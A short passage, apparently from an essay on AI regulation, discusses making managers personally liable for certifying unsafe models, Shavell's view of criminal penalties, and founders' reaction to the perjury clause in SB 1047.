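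Common Dreams recommends that Congress go further and consider making managers and directors personally liable, under civil and criminal law, if they certify a model as safe without taking due care. Shavell also considered criminal penalties, which can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, although prisons and prosecutions are expensive. Bankruptcy does not limit a prison sentence, which may be partly why founders reacted so strongly to the perjury clause in SB 1047, even though it would have affected hardly any of them.
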